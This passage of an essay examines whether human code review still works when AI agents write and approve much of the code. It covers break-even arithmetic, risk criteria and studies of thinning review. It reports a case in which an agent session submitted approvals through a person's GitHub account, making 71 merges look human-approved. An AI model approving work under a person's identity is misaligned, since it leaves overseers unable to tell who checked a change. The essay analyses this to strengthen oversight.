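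This is a serious substitute for some of what a reader does. A copy of the payment company's service that sometimes lost its replies could expose the second double charge, but only if somebody wrote a scenario in which an impatient customer presses the button again. An overall success rate can also hide rare disasters. If one run in 200 charges a customer twice and the others go well, the rate is still 99.5%. McCarthy gives no failure rates for the finished software. Willison had seen a demonstration, which confirms that the team works this way but not that the software is safe. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the practice disrupts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

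### When half an hour of reading is worth it

None of these companies publishes the estimate that Monperrus left out, but a team can make a rough one for itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading a change takes half an hour, 1% of changes hide a serious fault, and a reader catches 60% of those. Reading 1,000 changes then takes 500 hours and catches six faults, so each one takes about 83 hours to catch:

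0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.60) = 83 hours

Reading pays if a serious fault costs more than that once merged, over and above what it would have cost to fix beforehand. At $100 an hour, the threshold is about $8,300. It moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Situation | Hours to read | Changes with a serious fault | Faults a reader catches | Reading pays if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 1% | 60% | 83 hours |
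| Short change | 0.1 | 1% | 60% | 17 hours |
| Error-prone code | 0.5 | 5% | 60% | 17 hours |
| Good automated review first | 0.5 | 0.2% | 60% | 417 hours |
| The same, with subtler faults left | 0.5 | 0.2% | 30% | 833 hours |
| Three-minute skim | 0.05 | 1% | 5% | 100 hours |

Monperrus is in effect arguing that teams have moved from the starting case to one of the rows with automated review, where reading a change is worthwhile only if it prevents a fault five or ten times as expensive. If he is right, much routine reading is no longer worthwhile. But the mistake with the points rate gave away $200,000, or 2,000 hours at the same hourly rate, so reading that change would still have been worth the time. Skimming takes a tenth of the time, but if it catches only one fault in 20, it takes more time per fault caught than proper reading does.

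A team can take some of these inputs from its own history, but a count of reverts misses faults that nobody noticed and includes trivial ones. The hours lost per serious fault should be an average that includes rare disasters. If nine serious faults in ten lose 10 hours each and the tenth loses 2,000, the average is 209 hours, well above the starting threshold, even though most of the faults people remember took little time.

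Reading also leaves somebody who knows the code. If there is a 10% chance that the team will need that knowledge, and having it would save two hours, it is worth 0.2 hours on average. Catching faults then has to repay only the other 0.3 hours:

(0.5 − 0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60) = 50 hours

At a 25% chance, knowing the code saves enough time on average to make up for the half hour spent reading it, even if the reader never catches a fault. At a 10% chance, the threshold falls only slightly, to 79 hours, if a later agent can explain the code so well that prior knowledge saves only 15 minutes.

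Teams also have limited hours for reading, so how well they choose which changes to read can matter more than how many they read. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week, with an average of one serious fault among them. Its staff have 10 hours for reading, enough for 20 changes, and they notice 60% of the serious faults in the changes they read. If they pick the 20 at random, they catch 12% of all serious faults. If they can pick 20 that contain 70% of the serious faults, they catch 42%.

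### Criteria for leaving a change unread

The easiest way to sort changes is by who a fault would harm. The wrong colour on the badge harms hardly anyone, but a fault in the payment retry costs customers money, and they never agreed to the risk. If the team counts only its own hours, the threshold understates customers' losses, because it leaves out time such as a morning spent on the phone to the bank. Some harms, such as leaking private messages, can't sensibly be measured in hours.

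The team should then ask whether it could undo a change's effects as well as its code. Claude Ship posts instructions for undoing each change it pushes, and Honeycomb uses feature flags, which are switches that turn new code off without another release. These are good reasons to let more changes through unread, but reverting code that deleted customers' addresses wouldn't restore the addresses.

A fault can do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. One that costs the shop $50 an hour will cost about $8 if someone finds it in 10 minutes and about $50,000 if no one finds it for six weeks. Intercom's engineers watch their changes go live, so they will catch a crash but probably not a double charge.

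Good tests make a fault less likely to be merged, but only if they would fail on the faults that matter most. Before merging the payment code unread, the team should be able to name the test that would fail if the shop charged a customer twice. Tests that the agent wrote for the same change are weaker evidence. If the change edits an older test, as the change to the points rate did, a person should at least read that edit.

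Finally, the team should ask how long the code will be in use, since nobody is likely to need to understand the code for a two-day sale banner after the sale ends. But code that is used only briefly can still do serious harm, because a bug in a two-day discount can overcharge thousands of people.

For the shop, the criteria give roughly these answers:

| Change | Who a fault would harm | Can the shop undo the effects? | When would it show? | Who reads it before the merge? |
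|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge colour | Hardly anyone | Yes | At once | Nobody |
| Sales chart for staff | Staff who order stock | Mostly | Perhaps in weeks | Somebody, if orders depend on it |
| Free-shipping limit | Customers, by $5 each | Yes, with refunds | When a customer complains | A person checks the expected results |
| Points rate | The shop, and customers if it takes points back | Not once customers have spent them | That evening | A person reads the code |
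| Payment retry | Customers | Only with refunds | On a bank statement | A person reads the code |

A team can have a person read only part of a change. For the free-shipping limit, for example, someone who knows the rule can check the expected charges and leave the rest to the tests.

### Deciding which group a change belongs in

These answers are useful only if a person or tool can apply them before the merge without spending half an hour on each change. The simplest method is to sort by file, so that any change touching payments, refunds or points goes to a person. This would have caught the retry and the edit to the points rate. A rule based on size, like Intercom's, would have let both through, though it has other benefits.

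Sorting by file fails when a change in one place alters something elsewhere. Cutting the web server's 20-second limit to five would change one line in a configuration file, but more customers would see an error page while their first payment was still going through. Intercom describes a milder case, in which its agent objected to a one-line wording change. The engineers thought the agent was wrong until they found that the new text contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. Anyone sorting by file would have called that change harmless, and a human reader would probably have missed the problem too.

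An agent that traces what a change affects can therefore improve the sorting. It is safest to let it move changes only from the unread group to a person, because an agent that shares the author's misunderstanding could otherwise rate the payment retry as routine. For the same reason, the policy should list the changes that may go unread, and everything else should go to a person. A person should also read every change to the policy itself. Claude Ship loads its policy from a file in the repository, so a pull request could change the rules for who reads pull requests.

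Checking a sample afterwards, as Anthropic does, will catch few faults directly. Suppose the shop automatically approves 1,000 changes a month, 10 of them with a serious fault, and people read a random 5%. The sample will contain one of those faults every two months on average, and if its readers catch 60% of them, they will find one about every three months. Weighting the sample by risk helps. Planting faults, as Clinton's team does, is a quicker way to learn what the automated reviewer misses. If the shop gives the reviewer 20 changes that it knows to be wrong and the reviewer approves six, the shop learns in an afternoon that the reviewer misses roughly 30% of such faults, and can use that figure in the calculation.

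## Recognising approvals given without understanding

A list of changes that a person must read is only useful if that person has time to read them. Suppose the shop's approver has 10 hours a week for payments, refunds and points, and 20 changes arrive. He can spend half an hour on each. If agents double the number of changes and his hours stay the same, he can let half of them wait, or he can approve them all and read less. Delayed changes will bring complaints within days, but reading less will bring none, because an approval looks the same on the screen however long he spent reading.

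### What happened when one company doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company through this kind of growth. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers 12 months to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

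If the hours for reading had stayed fixed, each change would have received 1/2.09, or 48%, of the time it used to get. The changes also grew, from a median of 35 lines to 61, so the time for each line would have fallen further:

(1 ÷ 2.09) × (35 ÷ 61) = 0.27

This estimate is rough, because medians don't give the total number of lines, but it suggests that a reader with no extra time would have had about a quarter as long for each line.

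The company did find more reviewers, about 1.5 times as many as before. But the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load still doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
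| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though reviewers had a fixed amount of careful attention to give and simply approved most of the extra changes.

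A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to say. Human review also fell partly because, late in the study, the company began to let automated reviewers approve some changes. Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. After the target was announced, changes that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the same author's other changes of similar size that month, and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

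The usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-labelled changes were no more likely to open a bug fix in the next week or two, after He and colleagues adjusted for how active those developers were in general. This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, reverts don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, like the one in the shop's points scheme, and merge rates are a weak measure of quality when review has become more lenient.

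Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, also found signs of thinner review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People went on reviewing about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36% on changes with detectable AI use. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Much of the decline may therefore come from people doing the same amount of reviewing on far more code, though each line still gets less review.

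The Claude Code team would object to judging a change by whether a person read it. In a passage Willison quoted in October, they call "did a human read the code?" an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is a fair point, and an automated reviewer may well catch faults that a tired person misses. But approving a change without understanding it makes it harder to know which checks the change has had. If the approver assumes that the automated reviewer has studied the payment retry, and the people who set up the automated reviewer assume that the approver will, perhaps nobody checks what happens when a customer presses the button twice.

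### What public repositories record

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) compared 9,616 agent-written pull requests with 5,574 human-written ones from the same GitHub repositories. Of the agent-written ones, 71.08% had a recorded review, but agents alone had reviewed 57.63% of those. The share with any recorded human review is therefore:

0.7108 × (1 − 0.5763) = 0.301, or about 30%

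Of the human-written pull requests, 65.48% had a recorded review, and agents alone had reviewed 52.93% of those:

0.6548 × (1 − 0.5293) = 0.308, or about 31%

In these repositories, people left visible reviews on agents' changes about as often as on each other's. Most changes had no recorded human review, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

About 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, against under 2% on human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failing check has taken part in the review without necessarily judging the change. The other comments include short ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which Duma and colleagues could not reliably separate from real criticism. Some of the 30% may therefore involve very little evaluation.

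The true share of changes that people read could also be higher than 30%. Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it, and they warn that maintainers may read a change without commenting. At the company He and colleagues studied, about half of the pull requests had only a silent approval, and this method would have counted all of those as having no human review.

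Other counts of open-source projects seem to disagree. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people produced with AI received no review or comment from anybody else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the median project merges almost nothing without a review, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The samples differ, but both results could be true even of one sample. For example, if one busy project merges 9,100 changes without review, and nine small projects merge 100 each and review them all, then 91% of the changes go unreviewed although the median project reviews everything.

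Projects that merge agents' changes without review seem to choose which ones. According to *3100 Opinions*, these projects skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their refactors and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the figure was between 8% and 14% for every type. This looks more like a judgement about risk than general neglect. Still, a team that approves other changes because the tests passed should be wary of merging tests unread.

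### Approvals at a company with three engineers

Repository counts can't show how someone came to approve a particular change. Manji's study of Bashi AI comes closer, because he could compare GitHub's records with his agents' saved sessions and ask his colleagues what they had done.

The company builds software that analyses borrowers' financial documents for lenders. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company controls its systems, and planned to use its approvals as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. All three people who work on the code, Manji and two engineers, use agents.

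An agent session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and then submitted an approval through Manji's GitHub account, usually with a script that approved only if every automated check had passed. Manji examined the 86 pull requests that his account had approved since 28 September, excluding those opened by bots, and found that an agent had submitted every approval. Of the 263 merges from 3 October, 71 had no other valid approval, and all 71 were among those 86. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it, but GitHub showed one person's change and another person's approval.

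Manji made some of the decisions in those 71 cases himself, but GitHub shows the same entry for his decisions as for the agents'. The saved sessions show the agent's review but not whether Manji had read the code.

The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account. Manji couldn't check whether agents had submitted any of these approvals because he had no session files from the engineers' machines. Instead, he asked both engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, how far they agreed that they had read and understood every changed line of the agent-built pull requests they reviewed. E1 answered 3 out of 5 and said, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." E2 answered 4.

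E1 also has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and the final text before deciding whether to approve. So E1 exercises judgement when approving, but reads less than a colleague or an auditor might assume. A person who checks what an agent found may miss what the agent missed.

One of E1's reviews found a problem that the required check had missed. A test in an agent-built pull request had passed in that check, but when E1 ran it five times, it failed three times. E1 called the earlier pass "green by luck", and the team fixed the problem before merging. If the test fails 60% of the time, it has a 40% chance of passing a single run but only a 1% chance of passing all five (0.4⁵). A test that fails one time in five would pass all five runs about a third of the time, so rerunning works best on very unreliable tests.

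Both engineers said review helped most when they checked the code against something outside it. E1 did this in useful reviews by testing a claim against real data or repeated runs, while the least useful reviews "only re-confirmed what CI already showed" (CI is the system that runs the automated checks). E2 said review "mattered when I tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff", such as boundary values, and added little when E2 just read the diff. In the shop's examples, too, the approver found the refund fault by trying two refunds of $60, and would have needed the web server's settings to find the second double charge.

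These are the views of two people answering their manager, so we can't tell from them how common such habits are. They do show that one approval can conceal a lot, even when the approver was conscientious.

### Signs of an empty approval

A very fast approval is the easiest sign to look for. Someone who approves 600 changed lines 90 seconds after the pull request opens would have had to read nearly seven lines a second. But there can be good reasons for speed. The author and approver may have gone through the code together beforehand, or the approver may be renewing an earlier approval. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled at least one approval on a quarter of the pull requests Manji studied from the period after 28 September, because the branch had changed since the approval. Often the update only brought in other people's finished work. Approving again should take little effort if the diff is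 the same, and E1 said it took "close to zero effort" in that case.

A slow approval shows even less about whether the reviewer understood the code, because the pull request may have waited six hours for a reviewer who then spent 20 seconds on it. Averages from elsewhere are little help because they differ. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, though those from four of the five agents drew more comments, and suggests that simpler tasks may explain some of the differences in speed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes took longer. A team would do better to compare each approval time with the size of the change and with its own past approval times.

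Another sign is a large diff that nobody has commented on. One such diff means little, because it may consist of generated files that nobody needs to read, or the approver may have asked questions in person. In the projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, only 20–26% of ordinary pull requests had a human comment on a particular line. But an approver who comments on a fifth of changes has only about a 1% chance of being silent on 20 in a row (0.8²⁰). Such a run is worth asking about, although the changes may all have been easy.

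Comments can also be empty if they only repeat the description or the test results. On the refund change, the approver could have copied "All checks pass and refunds can't exceed the order total" from the pull request, and it is wrong. "I refunded $60 twice and the customer got $120" shows that somebody tried the change. The length of a comment is a poor guide now that agents draft reviews. On 14 October an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight connected pull requests in 10 minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The pull requests changed 1,325 lines in total. The reviews don't show whether the engineer had studied all the changes earlier that day or an agent had done most of the reading.

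The best sign that an approver didn't understand a change is that they can't answer a question about it afterwards. This tests understanding directly, while the other signs are indirect. An approver who can't explain the retry after six months may have understood it when they approved it and since forgotten, so the team should ask within a day or two. An approver who understands the change may also freeze when questioned, or struggle to explain it in a second language. And if the team only requires that somebody understand the change, an approver who can't explain it has still done their job if they can name a colleague who does understand it.

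Bodkin and colleagues say that measures such as review time and comment counts can help a team decide where to look but can't prove whether an approver understood the code. Turning these measures into targets would make them less reliable. If the shop required at least five minutes per approval, people would leave the page open while they did something else, and if it required a comment, an agent could write one.

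### Accounts and statements

The 71 approvals at Bashi AI were hard to interpret partly because Manji and his agents shared an account. He now recommends giving each agent role its own account and allowing only people to approve. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review, so separate accounts aren't enough. Manji suggests listing only people as code owners in a file and turning on the setting that requires an owner's approval before a merge. Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't meet that requirement.

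Bashi AI had not yet made this change three days after the study ended, so Manji can't report how well it works there. It would have forced him to approve those 71 changes himself or leave them to one of the engineers, but he could still have approved them without reading them. Manji also points out that having the agent record who made each decision wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent could write that record without asking anyone.

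Separate accounts show who approved, but the team also has to say what an approval claims. Going by E1's answers, an engineer's approval at Bashi AI claims that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that anybody read every line. This is a reasonable thing for an approval to mean, as long as nobody relying on it thinks it means more. The shop could write down two versions:

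For changes to payments, refunds and points, the approver's statement reads, "I have read every changed line, tried a case that could cost somebody money, and can explain the result." For other changes that need a human approver, it reads, "I have read the description and checked the automated reviewer's findings. I have not read every line."

The weaker statement is useful because it is likely to be true, though it may look like an admission of laziness. A colleague who sees it on a change to the sales chart knows to look at the code before building on it. If the only statement available claims a full reading, busy people will sign it without reading all the code.

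The shop should also state that approvals cannot be conditional. E1 approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. E1 had understood the problem, but the recorded approvals did not show this. An approver who wants something done first should request changes and approve later.

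People can sign a statement without meaning it, so a team needs some way to find out whether they do. Manji suggests asking reviewers from time to time what they read and what they leave to agents and automated checks. This worked at Bashi AI, where E1 answered frankly, but it relies on people describing their own habits accurately.

### Asking for an explanation afterwards

A team can sample past approvals and ask the approvers to explain the changes. Quizzes before a merge delay everyone slightly, whereas this takes longer per change but covers far fewer changes. Anthropic also samples automated approvals, but it looks for faults in the code rather than gaps in a person's understanding.

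The most detailed version is the "comprehension audit" that Bodkin and colleagues propose for companies developing the most advanced AI systems. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call the people responsible for it to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice. Those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display information, but not to produce answers. They don't each have to know everything, as long as someone knows each important aspect. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

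The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits that takes:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
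| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the work is poorly understood, 17 audits over three months have a 99% chance of revealing it. The table assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. If auditors notice only half of the cases, because people are good at sounding informed, the chance falls to about 90%.

The shop needs a much smaller check. It could pick two approvals a week at random from its payments, refunds and points code and spend 10 minutes on each. That makes 26 a quarter and takes a little over four hours of the approvers' time. A colleague opens the diff and asks the approver to predict, for example, what a second $60 refund on a $100 order would do. If one approval in 10 was given without understanding and the questions always expose it, the shop has about a 94% chance of finding at least one in the quarter. If it finds none, it can't conclude that all is well,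 because that would still happen about 6% of the time. It could also check approvals that look suspicious, such as very fast ones, but it should count them separately because they would make the team's overall record look worse than it is.

People may prepare when they know a question is coming. If an approver approves payment code on Monday and reads it properly only on Tuesday, because somebody might ask about it on Wednesday, the team gains a person who knows the code, but the approval was still given without understanding. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues want audits to come at short notice, and ask auditors to look for evidence of what people knew when they approved the work. They also expect audits to make people more careful from the start, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more.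 This probably applies to approvers too, but nobody has tested it with coding agents.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits in a real company either. Bodkin and colleagues say their grading rules are immature, and that adapting audits to ordinary software teams needs further research. They also worry that auditors who depend on a company for money or access will go easy on it. A colleague who asks an approver about a change at the shop has a milder version of this problem, because the approver may be asking about hers next week.

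They insist that failing an audit shouldn't lead to punishment or a worse performance review. The same rule should apply in the shop, or approvers will have agents prepare their answers. When an approver can't explain a change, the approver or a colleague should read it that day, while it is still easy to undo.

If several people fail, the team probably has more changes than it has time to read, and asking them harder questions won't help. He and colleagues advise companies to plan reviewing the way they plan coding, with targets for how much people review and how closely. If the shop's approver has time for 20 changes and 42 arrive, the shop can find another reader, merge fewer changes, or decide openly that some no longer need a reader.
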